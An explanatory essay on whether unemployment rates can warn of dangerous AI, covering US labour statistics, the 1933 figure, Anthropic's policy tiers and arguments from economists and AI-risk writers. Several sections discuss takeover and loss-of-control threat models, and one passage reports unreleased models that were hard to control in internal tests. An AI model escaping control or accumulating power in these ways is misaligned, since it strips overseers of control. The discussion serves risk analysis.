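# Unemployment as an early warning of dangerous AI progress

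## What the unemployment rate counts, and where the 25 percent figure comes from

The unemployment rate is the share of the labour force that has no job and is looking for one. Most governments publish it every month, and most adults know roughly what a bad number looks like. Some people who worry about artificial intelligence (AI) now propose watching the rate for signs that AI has become powerful enough to be dangerous. They reason that a technology able to replace a large part of the workforce can probably do many other things too. The level they often name is 25 percent, roughly the US rate at the worst point of the Great Depression.

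"Dangerous" progress here means advances that make possible large-scale misuse, loss of human control or a runaway acceleration of AI research. None of these is a labour-market event, which is the first problem with using unemployment as a warning. A threshold is meant to mark when to act, so the right threshold depends on the action, and people often treat two very different actions as one.

A government could use the unemployment rate for two purposes. One is helping workers. A government that wants to extend benefits when many people can't find jobs needs to know how many can't, and the unemployment rate comes close to measuring that. The other is responding to AI itself, for instance by restricting a dangerous system. For that purpose, the rate is only an indirect measure of what AI can do. The capability has to exist, employers have to adopt it and then cut jobs or stop hiring, and the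 people affected have to look for other work and fail to find it. If any of these steps doesn't happen, AI won't raise the unemployment rate.

Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, keeps these purposes in separate documents. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential* introduces an Advanced AI Framework, which covers independent evaluation and government authority to block dangerous deployments, and an Economic Policy Framework, which covers workers and contains the unemployment trigger. Anthropic would also support rules to slow displacement if job losses outpaced the economy's ability to adapt. Such rules would slow AI too, but the justification for them is economic. Transformer's *Why no one can agree on what AI will do to jobs* similarly treats sharply rising unemployment as a possible signal of "more profound disruptions", meaning disruptions to work and income. Anyone who uses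 a number from this discussion as an alarm for loss of control has to argue separately that unemployment would indicate it.

### How the US rate comes about

The US figure comes from the Current Population Survey, a household survey that the government has run every month since 1940. Interviewers ask what people did during one particular week. The survey covers everyone aged 16 or over outside the armed forces and institutions such as prisons and nursing homes, and each person ends up in one of three groups: employed, unemployed, or outside the labour force. The rate is then

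unemployed ÷ (employed + unemployed) × 100.

According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Concepts and Definitions (CPS)*, anyone who did at least one hour of paid work in the survey week is employed. To count as unemployed, a person must have no job, be available for work, and have taken at least one active step to find a job in the past four weeks. Sending an application or asking a friend for leads is an active step, but just scrolling through job adverts is not. The one exception is that people on temporary layoff who expect their employer to call them back count as unemployed even if they don't search.

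The unemployment rate includes unemployed people whether or not they claim benefits. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Frequently Asked Questions*, last updated in 2015, put the share of unemployed people receiving regular unemployment insurance at only about a third over the preceding decade. Counting people who don't claim makes the survey more useful for tracking AI's effects, because many of the fears are about entry-level work. A graduate who has never held a job usually doesn't qualify for benefits, but the survey counts her as unemployed as long as she keeps applying.

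The unemployment rate leaves out people without jobs who have stopped looking for work. In November 2026 the rate was 4.0 percent, or 6.9 million people, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026). Another 5.5 million people wanted a job but were not counted as unemployed, because they had not looked for work in the past four weeks or could not have started a job. Counting them would raise the rate to about 7 percent. Only 328,000 of them were "discouraged workers", the Bureau's term for people who have recently stopped looking because they believe there is no job for them. A further 4.5 million people were working part time because they could not get full-time hours, and the official rate counts them as employed.

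### What happens when 100 people lose their jobs

If a town has 1,600 adults, of whom 950 have jobs and 50 are looking for work, its unemployment rate is 50 out of 1,000, or 5 percent. The rate leaves out the other 600, who are students, retired people, carers and so on. If an employer then replaces 100 workers with software, the effect on the rate depends on what those workers do next.

| What happens next | With a job | Unemployed | Outside the labour force | Unemployment rate | Share of adults with a job |
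|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (Before the job losses) | 950 | 50 | 600 | 5.0% | 59.4% |
| All 100 look for work | 850 | 150 | 600 | 15.0% | 53.1% |
| All 100 pick up a few paid hours a week | 950 | 50 | 600 | 5.0% | 59.4% |
| All 100 stop looking | 850 | 50 | 700 | 5.6% | 53.1% |
| All 100 stop looking, and so do 20 of the original 50 | 850 | 30 | 720 | 3.4% | 53.1% |

When the people who lost their jobs leave the labour force, the denominator shrinks and the rate rises slightly. It falls below 5 percent only if some of the people who were already searching also stop, which is plausible in a town where 100 experienced workers have just lost their jobs. More likely, the 100 search for some months, which raises the rate to 15 percent, and then give up, which lowers it to 5.6 percent. That drop looks like a recovery even though nobody has found work.

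The national figures for November 2026 somewhat resembled the last row. The rate fell by a tenth of a point while payrolls shrank by 6,000 jobs. Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, reported that the rate fell because the labour force lost about 178,000 people, which economists call the wrong reason. If those people had stayed and counted as unemployed, the rate would have remained at 4.1 percent. From November 2025 to November 2026, the rate fell from 4.5 to 4.0 percent even though about 120,000 fewer people had jobs.

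This doesn't mean that AI is driving people out of the labour force. The number of people outside it who want a job fell by 547,000 in November, and the number of discouraged workers fell too, whereas both would be expected to rise if many job seekers were giving up. Carl Weinberg of High Frequency Economics, whom Rainey quotes, called the report "awesomely strong" and argued that most people who want to work already have jobs. He may well be right, but a rate of 4.0 percent is also compatible with a much gloomier explanation, so anyone using the rate as an alarm would need other data to choose between them.

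A month's survey can also be skipped. There is no unemployment rate for October 2025 because the federal government was shut down and didn't collect the data.

### The terms of warning

An indicator here is a quantity that people watch because it moves with something they can't easily observe. Its threshold is the value they treat as a warning. The lead time is the time from the warning to the event, and it is negative if the event comes first. A false alarm is a warning when there is no danger, and a miss is a failure to warn of a real one.

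Lowering a threshold generally gives earlier warning but more false alarms. Raising it does the reverse and also causes more misses. Whether an alarm is false depends on whether the indicator is meant to warn about AI or to trigger extended benefits, so a level that suits one purpose can be useless for the other. If a banking crisis pushes unemployment to 10 percent while nothing remarkable happens in AI, the alarm is false as a warning about AI, but it is still right to extend benefits, because people without wages need money whatever the cause. If an AI system helps someone build a biological weapon while unemployment sits at 4 percent, the indicator has failed as a warning about AI but worked correctly as a benefits trigger.

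### The 1933 figure

The 25 percent figure was originally an estimate of US unemployment in 1933. The rate peaked that year at 24.9 percent in the Bureau's standard series, and was 25.2 percent in a second series by the economist Stanley Lebergott. Both series use the same count of 12.83 million unemployed people and differ only in their estimates of the labour force's size.

There was no official monthly unemployment rate at the time. The Committee on Economic Security, which planned the US Social Security system in the mid-1930s, complained that it lacked adequate unemployment statistics and had to resort to estimates. The Bureau compiled its own preliminary figures for 1929 to 1939 only in 1945, and Lebergott described the revised method in 1948. The 25 percent figure is therefore a reconstruction, and the official version was produced about twelve years after the period it describes.

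Economists also dispute what the figure measures. Darby (1975), in *Three-and-a-Half Million U.S. Employees Have Been Mislaid*, pointed out that the standard series counted people in federal emergency jobs as unemployed. These people worked for New Deal programmes such as the Civilian Conservation Corps, often for 24 to 40 hours a week. The statisticians of the day did not count them as employed because they wanted to know how many regular jobs the economy lacked, and a temporary government job was not a regular job. Darby argued that a person who has taken a job and stopped searching is employed, whatever the government's motive for hiring.

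The correction is large for most of the decade. It lowers Lebergott's 1936 rate from 17.0 to 10.1 percent. It lowers the Bureau's 1933 rate only from 24.9 to 24.0 percent, because the federal programmes had barely begun.

A footnote to one of Darby's tables gives the bigger adjustment for 1933. About 1.7 million more people were on work relief run by states and cities, and counting them as employed as well would lower the rate to 20.6 percent, or 20.9 on Lebergott's figures. Darby did not favour doing this because those people typically worked a few hours a week for less than a fifth of normal full-time earnings, so they had both the time and the incentive to look for something better. But he conceded, correctly given the one-hour rule, that a strict reading of the modern definition would make them employed. On this point, the 1933 figure comparable to today's 4.0 percent is closer to 21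 percent than to 25.

A reply in *Economic Inquiry*, *Three‐and‐a‐Half Million Workers Never Were Lost* (1978), disputed the revision. It rejected the idea that relief work had fully displaced other employment, and argued that far more people wanted jobs than could get them. If that is right, the old series better shows how badly the private economy had failed, even though it does not follow modern definitions. The choice between the two series would matter again if a government responded to AI job losses with a large public jobs programme. Under current definitions, everyone it hired would count as employed, so the unemployment rate would fall without any change in what AI could do.

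The 25 percent figure has no special significance. An alarm set at exactly 25.0 percent would have gone off by 1933 on Lebergott's series but not on the Bureau's. Unemployment can also exceed 25 percent, as it has in Spain and Greece this century.

### How 25 percent entered the AI debate

The best-known forecast of AI unemployment is 10–20 percent, not 25. In May 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said in an interview for Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to that level within one to five years. He also described a possible future in which cancer is cured, the economy grows by 10 percent a year and "20% of people don't have jobs". He presumably meant a 20 percent unemployment rate, because the share of American adults without a job was already much higher than that, at about 41 percent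 in November 2026, most of them by choice or because of age. The two measures are easy to confuse, and a threshold that didn't specify which one it used would be impossible to apply.

Even a forecast of 10–20 percent unemployment is far outside the mainstream. Transformer compared it with a Goldman Sachs estimate that unemployment would rise by about half a percentage point while workers adjust, and noted that US unemployment has stayed above 10 percent for an extended period only once on record, during the Depression.

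The 25 percent figure came from Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, and referred only to recent college graduates. In November 2025, he said that unemployment in that group could reach 25 percent within two to three years, according to Fore's *Unemployment could hit 25% among recent grads and trigger ‘unprecedented’ social disruption* (2025). The group's rate was already 9.3 percent. By April 2026, Warner had raised the figure to 30 percent within two years, according to Semafor's *Sen. Warner says job disruptions from AI are a ‘hair on fire’ moment* (2026).

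A 25 percent unemployment rate among graduates would be a disaster for them but would hardly change the national figure. If a group makes up 2 percent of the labour force, a rise in its unemployment rate from 9 to 25 percent adds about a third of a point to the total. Warner's number is therefore hardly comparable with the national rate in 1933. People discussing AI risk also use the Depression peak as a rough lower bound on the unemployment that could destabilise the US government. In that use, unemployment is itself the danger rather than a sign of what AI can do.

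Then came the document that people now cite most often for 25 percent, and the figure isn't in it. In June 2026 Anthropic (2026) published its Economic Policy Framework, a set of proposals for US policy arranged by how badly AI disrupts work. The company made unemployment its "primary trigger", on the grounds that most people know what the rate means, that statisticians publish it regularly and that it shows directly how the labour market is doing. There are three tiers:

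- about 5 percent unemployment, where the headline looks normal but workers may be changing jobs faster than they can adapt;
- about 10 percent, which Anthropic calls recession-level disruption;
- unemployment "exceeding historical peaks", alongside an economy producing record output.

The responses range from savings accounts and training at the lowest level to new taxes and long-term income support at the highest. Anthropic also wants governments to watch labour force participation, underemployment, wages and labour's share of national income, because people may keep their jobs while their pay and job security get worse.

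The top tier has no number, and it isn't obvious what the number should be. The highest rate in the monthly survey is just under 15 percent, from April 2020. The highest in the reconstructed series is from 1933, and is between 21 and 25 percent depending on who counts as employed.

The press supplied the 25 percent figure. Gizmodo's *What Happens If AI Causes 25% Unemployment?* cited the 1933 peak and said that the top tier "presumably means higher than 25%". That was a fair guess, and Gizmodo worded it as one. On June 11, the day after the framework came out, Smart AI Trends' blog post *Anthropic Puts a Number on It* (2026) cited Gizmodo but dropped the qualification, saying that Anthropic had acknowledged that AI could push unemployment to 25 percent.

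Other coverage stayed closer to the text. Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic just proposed taxing itself to pay for the jobs its AI destroys*, focused on the initial $200 million for research on AI's effects on jobs and the economy. Windfall Trust's *Brief #14* summarized the tiers and kept the wording "exceeds historical peaks" for the last one.

Anthropic does not forecast 25 percent unemployment or any other rate in its framework, and says it can't tell how much displacement there will be. The company's best-known forecast is still Amodei's 10–20 percent, whose five-year window ends in May 2030. In July 2026 Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, argued in an essay that AI had so far caused no material rise in US unemployment. Fortune (2026) described his argument as in sharp tension with Amodei's warnings.

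## Deciding what to warn of: does danger come before or after mass joblessness?

Unemployment can warn of dangerous AI only if it rises before the danger arrives, and whether it does will depend on the danger. Some dangers require AI to have spread through much of the economy, while others require only one capable system and one person with access to it.

Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, sort the risks by cause. Misuse means people deliberately using AI to do harm, for example to build a biological weapon. Misalignment means AI systems pursuing goals that nobody intended, and at worst humans lose control of them. Systemic risks come from the way AI fits into society, with no single culprit, and they include mass unemployment. Grey and Segerie put self-improving AI under misalignment, but this section covers it separately because it relates to jobs differently.

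### Misuse takes only one user

*A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) argues that harm could come early because of what economists call weak links. Most work is a chain of tasks, and the slowest task limits the whole chain. A computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert. AI therefore speeds up economic growth only once it can do the vast majority of the tasks. An attacker, however, can do serious harm to everyone who depends on the chain by breaking just one link. In Jones's example, a criminal could use an AI that is superhuman at software engineering to hack the financial system or a virology lab.

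Weak links also protect jobs. McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, found no job in O*NET, the US Labor Department's catalogue of occupations, for which Claude handled every task (reported in Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why we haven't seen a white-collar bloodbath*). Employers can still cut staff when AI does most of a job, since five people may then be able to do the work of ten. But they need the AI to be reliable across a lot of varied work, whereas a criminal may need it to succeed only once.

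So the danger from misuse probably comes before mass unemployment. An AI that writes malicious software well also writes ordinary software well, so programmers might lose work at about the time that hacking gets easier. Even then, job losses would show up among programmers long before they changed the national unemployment rate.

### Karnofsky's argument about the order

Many people assume that joblessness is the near-term problem with AI and that anything stranger is decades further off. Karnofsky, in *"Technological unemployment" AI vs. "most important century" AI*, argues that the order could easily be the reverse. His argument has four steps:

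1. Losing a job to a machine doesn't usually lead to lasting unemployment. If AI replaced America's more than 3 million truck drivers, they would get other jobs, as people have done through centuries of automation. When Karnofsky wrote, the unemployment rate was about where it had been 50 years earlier.
2. To keep those drivers out of work for good, AI would have to outperform them at essentially every task that anyone would pay for. That includes caring for people who want human company, intricate manual work, interviewing neighbours for a survey, and perhaps working on small, picturesque farms. Some of these jobs could pay well, because automation elsewhere would make the customers richer.
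3. AI that made low-skilled workers unemployable would therefore have to do everything that, say, 10 percent of people can do. That takes very good robots as well as very good software.
4. AI that could do everything today's successful scientists and engineers do might not need the same hands or social skills. Karnofsky calls this PASTA, short for "process for automating scientific and technological advancement". It could arrive first and cause a productivity explosion, or even human extinction, while everyone was still employable.

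He gives this order only "a solid chance". He also thinks that if joblessness did come first, danger would probably follow soon after. He suspects that people who expect AI to outcompete low-skilled workers soon and high-skilled workers only decades later are assuming that the same things are hard for AI as for people.

Much historical evidence supports the first step. *Five misunderstandings about AI's labor impacts* makes the same point with buggy drivers, who moved to other work when cars arrived. But it adds that a lawyer or software engineer might search for a long time before finding work that AI can't do, or accept lower pay, so widespread short-term unemployment is possible. Karnofsky briefly sets temporary unemployment aside because he sees no case that it would differ much from the job destruction and creation that goes on all the time.

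That is reasonable, since he is asking how capable AI must be to make people permanently useless to employers. But it is a serious gap for anyone who wants to use the unemployment rate as a warning, because the rate doesn't distinguish temporary from permanent joblessness.

A rough calculation shows that AI could more than double the unemployment rate by being good at only five occupations, even if everyone who lost a job found another. The November 2026 figures in Money Tracker Daily's *Jobs Report* (2026) imply a labour force of about 172 million. Suppose 3 million truck drivers lost their jobs over a year and each searched for six months. Once that pattern was established, about 1.5 million of them would be unemployed at any one time, adding 0.9 percentage points to the rate. If AI did the same to five occupations of that size in the same year, it would add 4.4 points, raising the rate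 from 4.0 to 8.4 percent.

So unemployment could rise well before AI reached the level in Karnofsky's second step, if employers adopted it fast enough. But such a rise would be poor evidence of dangerous AI, since a few narrow systems could cause it. Only very high and lasting unemployment would imply AI as capable as he describes, and by then, if he is right, the AI might have been dangerous for some time.

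The second step is also probably too strong. Employers care about cost as well as quality, so AI could replace a worker without outperforming her. Transformer mentions that its writer's relative lost her job because "AI could do it worse for free." If this happened across the economy, it could cause lasting unemployment with less capable AI than Karnofsky assumes.

How far job losses could go depends on wages. Leicht, in *AI & Jobs*, expects two phases of automation. In the early phase, AI takes over some tasks and people move to others. Later, AI agents can do so many kinds of work that there aren't enough other fields to move to. People then keep their jobs only through comparative advantage, by specializing in work where AI's lead over them is smallest, even if AI is better at all of it. Leicht thinks this protection would gradually fail, because computing keeps getting cheaper while wages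 can fall only so far.

He guesses that the phases might be five years apart, and he warns that the early one will make people who fear the later one look wrong, because new jobs will appear and employment will be stable just when preparation is most urgent. If he is right, low unemployment is weak evidence that nothing worse is coming. According to Transformer, the data so far are likewise consistent with either an ordinary technological transition or the start of something far more disruptive.

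Karnofsky's last step looks strongest for AI research. A biologist needs a person or machine to run the experiment, whereas a large part of AI research consists of writing code, running it and reading the results. Caregiving and farm work are not weak links in AI research, but other weak links could still slow it down, for example if AI wrote all the code but people had to choose the experiments or wait for more chips.

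### Automating AI research would barely move the rate

If AI took over AI research, each generation of models could help build the next one faster. Many people worry most about this runaway acceleration, and the national unemployment rate is one of the worst indicators of it.

Suppose, for illustration, that 100,000 Americans work on developing AI models, and that they all lose their jobs at once and can't find others. That would add about 0.06 percentage points to the unemployment rate, which the government publishes to one decimal place. In November 2026, the labour force shrank by nearly 200,000 people for other reasons.

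The researchers might not lose their jobs anyway. A company whose researchers suddenly became much more productive could hire more of them, or keep them on to check what the AI was doing. Faster progress could even reduce unemployment for a while by attracting investment. Commenting on the November jobs figures, Rainey credited heavy AI investment with helping manufacturers, who added 13,000 jobs in a month when total employment fell.

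Most economists who study AI and jobs assume that people will go on doing much of the innovating. McCrory, who in July did not expect AI to raise unemployment noticeably within a year, conceded that if AI began to automate innovation itself, standard economic models allow for something like a "singularity", in which growth becomes explosive. His unemployment forecast therefore does not imply that people will keep doing AI research.

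### Loss of control could be sudden or slow

Grace (2026), in *AI unemployment and AI extinction are often the same*, argues that joblessness and extinction should not be treated as separate issues. In her account, the risk of extinction comes from building AI that does everything better than people, turning it into independent agents and failing to give those agents the right goals. The agents might then take over in a single move, or they might gain power as people already do, by earning and investing money, persuading others and engaging in politics. She thinks it implausible that people could be unemployable and still do well at political strategy, so mass unemployment would be the most visible part of a much wider loss of power.

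Grace accepts that danger and mass joblessness could each happen without the other. A very capable AI might decide to kill everyone while most people still had jobs, or AI might take all the jobs and treat people well.

The unemployment rate would be of little use in warning of a sudden takeover, because an AI could escape control inside the company that built it, before any customer had used it to replace workers. The rate could be more useful in warning of a slow loss of human power, since people would probably lose jobs along the way, but it would have to rise while people still had enough influence to change course.

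### The case that danger has to pass through the workplace

Some computer scientists think this focus on capabilities is mistaken. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor describe a long causal chain between what AI can do and how it affects society. They think both benefits and risks appear when people deploy AI, not when companies develop it.

They divide the chain into four stages. Developers first improve the underlying models, then turn them into usable products. Individuals then have to learn to use the products, and organisations and laws have to adapt. Each stage has its own speed limit, and better models don't remove the limits on later stages. American air traffic control still relies on mid-20th-century technology, although the drawbacks of not modernising it are obvious.

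Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's impacts to be gradual even if capabilities advance rapidly, and they apply the same reasoning to self-improving AI. An AI that redesigned itself would still need things from the outside world that a better design wouldn't supply, including permission to act.

The case for unemployment as an indicator follows quite naturally, although the paper doesn't make it. To do serious damage, an AI needs control over things like money, machinery and institutions, which people now control, mostly as part of their jobs. If companies and governments handed over that control on a large scale, many of those people would no longer be needed. Unemployment would then rise while AI was still gaining power, leaving time to react.

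There is some evidence that businesses are slow to adopt AI. Zhao's (赵) *Anthropic首席经济学家前瞻“AI未来”* reports that McCrory discussed this at Harvard on September 24, 2026, with Jason Furman, formerly President Obama's chief economist. McCrory said that the range of tasks models can complete on their own doubles every four to seven months. But he also cited research that found general-purpose technologies of the 20th century took about 50 years to spread through the economy. He thinks AI is spreading much faster. Large companies keep their data in separate systems, and models can't do much with it until somebody reorganizes it. Reorganizing it costs money before it brings any gain.

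The economist Robin Hanson reached a similar conclusion from the history of innovation. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), he argued that progress in most fields comes from many small advances and only a few big ones. He expected AI to follow the same pattern and cause small, visible problems before any large ones, so that people could learn from them as they learn about road safety from individual car crashes. He suggested tracking how automated American jobs are, using O*NET's ratings of about 800 occupations on a scale from one to five, and watching for a break in the trend.

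Hanson's proposal is close to a labour-market alarm for AI, but it would measure automation rather than unemployment. He found that greater automation of a job had almost no effect on its wages or on how many people did it, so automation could increase for years while the unemployment rate stayed flat. He also acknowledged that his measure would track AI's actual effects and not "extreme tail possibilities". He added that if AI leapt ahead suddenly in one place, people would have to act before the leap.

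Hanson thought human-level AI was probably at least a century away, which looks much less plausible in 2026 than it did in 2019. But he could still be right that progress will be gradual, even if human-level AI arrives sooner than he expected.

The bigger problem is that slow diffusion makes unemployment a late measure of capability. If employers take ten years to adopt what AI can already do, the unemployment rate could be about ten years out of date. Hanson noticed that in surveys of AI researchers, the dates given for most people losing their jobs were roughly twice as far off as the dates for computers being able to do almost everything. He thought the answers were inconsistent, but they make sense if adoption is slow. They also imply many years in which AI could do nearly anything and most people still had jobs.

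The main disagreement is over whether that period would be safe. Narayanan and Kapoor think people can keep control of AI even without solving alignment (getting AI to have the goals its developers intend), and that keeping control doesn't look especially hard. But they say a reader could coherently accept their economic views and reject their views on safety. Anyone relying on unemployment as a warning needs both sets of views to be right, because slow adoption by employers doesn't protect against a criminal who adopts AI immediately or a developer who loses control of a model in its own data centre.

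Although Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's effects to come slowly, they propose to measure capabilities directly rather than watch unemployment. They plan to turn their Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which compares AI agents on tests, into an early warning system for when agents become capable enough to transform particular kinds of work.

### When losing the work is part of the danger

Unemployment is most plausible as a warning in a scenario with no attack or takeover. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could permanently lose their influence over society through ordinary decisions to use AI where it works better than they do.

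They start by explaining why economies and governments serve people even moderately well. Part of the reason is deliberate action, such as voting, striking and choosing what to buy, but they put more weight on these institutions' need for people. Workers earn wages and spend them, so companies make what workers want. In the United States, consumer spending is around 70 percent of the economy, and labour's share of national income has stayed near 60 percent for over a century. Governments need people to pay taxes, staff the administration and serve in the army, so even dictators have a reason to keep their populations reasonably healthy and educated.

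If AI does the work, companies have less reason to produce for people who earn little, and governments that tax AI profits have less reason to care what citizens want. Kulveit and colleagues compare such governments to states that rely on oil revenue, which depend less on their citizens and tend to be less responsive to them. A government could also use AI to watch and police the population, so protest would no longer be much of a threat. All of this could happen without any AI rebelling, because companies that kept people in charge would lose business to those that didn't, and countries would face similar pressure from their rivals.

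The loss of paid work therefore causes much of the harm in this scenario, because it removes people's main source of bargaining power. A rise in unemployment would be an early stage of the danger as well as a sign of it. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a similar sequence, in which widespread use of AI displaces people from viable jobs until they can't afford basic necessities. It concludes that much of the risk management would have to happen after AI is in use, by managing how it enters society and making sure people's needs are met.

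But the unemployment rate could stay low even then. Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder version in which people stay comfortable while losing influence. The economy grows quickly, and people live on investments, government payments or a basic income while labour's share of national income falls towards zero. Many of them would not be looking for work, so they would not count as unemployed. Leicht expects political pressure to keep some people in jobs that no longer serve much purpose, and they would count as employed.

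Wages could also be a misleading signal. Kulveit and colleagues include a simplified model in which AI takes over a growing share of tasks until none are left for people. Wages rise at first, then collapse before automation is complete. A government that waited for workers to become worse off would get its warning late, possibly after companies and schools had stopped investing in human skills.

The usual response to high unemployment may also make things worse in one way. If the government supports everyone who loses a job to AI, people become dependent on the government just as it stops depending on them. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden. A successful benefits programme could therefore hide the danger by removing the hardship that would otherwise alert people to it, though that isn't a good reason to let people go hungry.

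Researchers disagree about how likely all this is. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes such scenarios and points out that they all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. Narayanan and Kapoor would add that a slow process gives people many opportunities to intervene. Kulveit and colleagues answer a version of this objection by arguing that people might notice the problem and still fail to stop it, because the companies that gain from AI would use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion. They admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing this.

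If the scenario is right, unemployment would probably rise before people had lost most of their political power, because elections and laws change more slowly than employment. Unemployment would therefore give clearer advance warning of this danger than of the others. The scenario's proponents still recommend additional measures, including AI's share of the economy. A later section discusses what could supplement the unemployment rate.

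### What happened in 2026

The second half of 2026 is a partial test, because AI capabilities advanced very quickly while the American labour market stayed fairly calm. Unemployment was 4.2 percent in June. When Furman and McCrory met in late September, Furman put it at 4.1 percent and called the mismatch between the technology and the economic data the biggest mystery in the field. The rate was still 4.1 percent in October and fell to 4.0 percent in November, the latest figure.

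On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) that Alpöge found the proof with Claude. Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a problem in theoretical computer science open since the late 1970s. *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, describes these proofs. On November 24, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026) that both companies had models that were far more powerful than their public ones and had been hard to contain or control in internal tests.

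On December 5, the companies published a *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026). While testing unreleased models, each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They withheld the methods and said there was no immediate threat to the public. Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that the discovery was new and valid, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026).

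| Date in 2026 | Event | Latest published US unemployment rate |
|---|---|---|
| November 20 | Proof of the Riemann hypothesis | 4.1% (October) |
| November 23 | Proofs of VP ≠ VNP | 4.1% (October) |
| November 24 | Report of stronger, hard-to-control unreleased models | 4.1% (October) |
| December 5 | Announcement of weaknesses in internet cryptography | 4.0% (November) |

The cryptographic discovery comes closest to dangerous progress in the sense used here. Criminals who got hold of a model that can find such weaknesses could misuse it on a large scale. An unemployment alarm set at 5 percent, Anthropic's lowest tier, would have given no warning, and neither would one set at 10 or 25. Companies can't replace workers with unreleased models they don't have access to, so the most capable systems had almost no effect on the unemployment rate.

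The proofs are harmless in themselves, but they support Karnofsky's suspicion that AI might master some very difficult intellectual work before it can do many ordinary jobs. Mathematics suits AI unusually well, because it needs no laboratory and a computer can check the answer. The proofs are therefore weaker evidence of how soon AI could take over a science that depends on experiments.

Furman told a story at Harvard about how badly AI capabilities predict employment. A few years earlier, experts at a leading AI lab had shown him charts projecting how good the models would be by 2026, and had told him that the jobs they were discussing would basically be gone by now. He rolled his eyes at both predictions. The models turned out even better than the experts had expected, but the unemployment rate hardly changed.

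None of this settles the argument between Karnofsky and those who expect slow diffusion. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect rapid progress in AI to have little immediate effect on the economy, so both sides would have predicted low unemployment in November. No catastrophe followed from the discoveries, and the companies reported the cryptographic weaknesses to the US government before announcing them. The events show that a potentially dangerous capability can arrive while unemployment is low, but not that a disaster can.

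The shrinking labour force also helped keep unemployment low. It lost about a million people over the year, according to Rainey, so the economy needed fewer new jobs to hold the rate steady. In Xinhua's *U.S. unexpectedly sheds jobs in November* (2026), the economist Dean Baker noted that job growth had averaged only 47,000 a month over the previous three months. With net immigration close to zero, he said, most estimates suggest that this is enough to stop unemployment rising. In a year with more immigration, the same weak hiring might have pushed the rate up, even with no difference in AI.

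## Choosing which labour-market series to watch

The headline unemployment rate is one of hundreds of figures in the monthly US jobs report, and AI could affect some of the others sooner. To choose between them, a designer needs to know what each series counts, how quickly it comes out and how big a change has to be to be meaningful. The designer also needs to know whether the series would include the people who lose out to AI, since employers can shrink their workforce without dismissing anyone.

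### Why a hiring freeze can leave the rate flat

Suppose a company has 1,000 staff, and 100 of them leave every year to retire or take other jobs. If AI allows the company to manage with 900, it can get there by not hiring for a year. The 100 people it would have hired lose out. Those with jobs elsewhere can keep them, but new graduates have no job to keep, so a hiring freeze hits them first.

The national unemployment rate may not rise when jobs become harder to find, because fewer people may be losing them. Suppose 96 people have jobs and 4 are looking for one. If 1 percent of the employed lose their jobs each month and 24 percent of the unemployed find one, about one person moves in each direction and unemployment stays at 4 percent. If both percentages halve, the unemployment rate is the same, but the average search takes about eight months instead of four. The US labour market in November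 2026 may have been somewhat like this. Rainey quotes Heather Long of Navy Federal Credit Union, who described it as stuck in a "low hire, low fire" situation.

New entrants are also a small group. According to the October 2026 jobs report from the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), 778,000 unemployed people had never worked before, or about 0.5 percent of the labour force. If a freeze doubled their number, the headline rate would rise by slightly less than half a percentage point.

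The unemployment rate counts people without jobs as unemployed only if they are looking for work. A graduate who can't find a job may start a master's degree or stop looking, and a 60-year-old may retire earlier than planned. For this reason, Anthropic warns in a study of AI and unemployment that slower hiring of young people may not show up in the rate.

### U-6 and the other official measures

BLS publishes six measures of unemployment, of which the headline rate is U-3. U-1 counts only people who have been unemployed for at least 15 weeks, and U-2 counts only those who lost a job or finished a temporary one. The other three are broader than U-3:

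- U-4 adds discouraged workers.
- U-5 also adds everyone else who wants a job, is available and has looked in the past year but not in the past four weeks.
- U-6 also adds people who work part time because they can't get full-time hours.

In October 2026 U-3 was 4.1 percent and U-6 was 7.9 percent.

Unlike U-3, U-6 would show the effect if AI led employers to cut hours instead of jobs. In the town of 1,600 adults described earlier, 100 people lost their jobs and picked up a few paid hours a week. U-3 stayed at 5 percent, but U-6 would have risen by 10 points if all 100 wanted full-time work.

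U-6 is less good at counting people who have given up looking for work. About 6.0 million people outside the labour force wanted a job in October, but only 1.6 million of them met the conditions for U-6. Early retirees and master's students usually don't meet them.

U-6 also tends to move with U-3. In BLS's *Chart 6. Alternative measures of labor underutilization, quarterly averages, seasonally adjusted, 1994–2022*, U-3 fell from 6.6 to 4.6 percent between early 1994 and early 1998, while U-6 fell from 11.5 to 8.4 percent. When the two diverge, it is often because of noise. The number of involuntary part-timers jumped by 339,000 in October 2026, pushing U-6 up 0.3 percentage points while U-3 fell. The number of involuntary part-timers then dropped by 8 percent the next month, according to Marketplace's *The number of part-time workers who want full-time jobs fell in November* (2026).

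### Counting everyone without a job

The labour force participation rate, which was 61.8 percent in November 2026, falls when people stop looking for work, but it also falls when the population ages. Just over half of the 105 million adults outside the labour force in October were 65 or older, and most of them would be outside it with or without AI. Participation doesn't fall when someone loses a job and keeps searching, so it would react late to layoffs.

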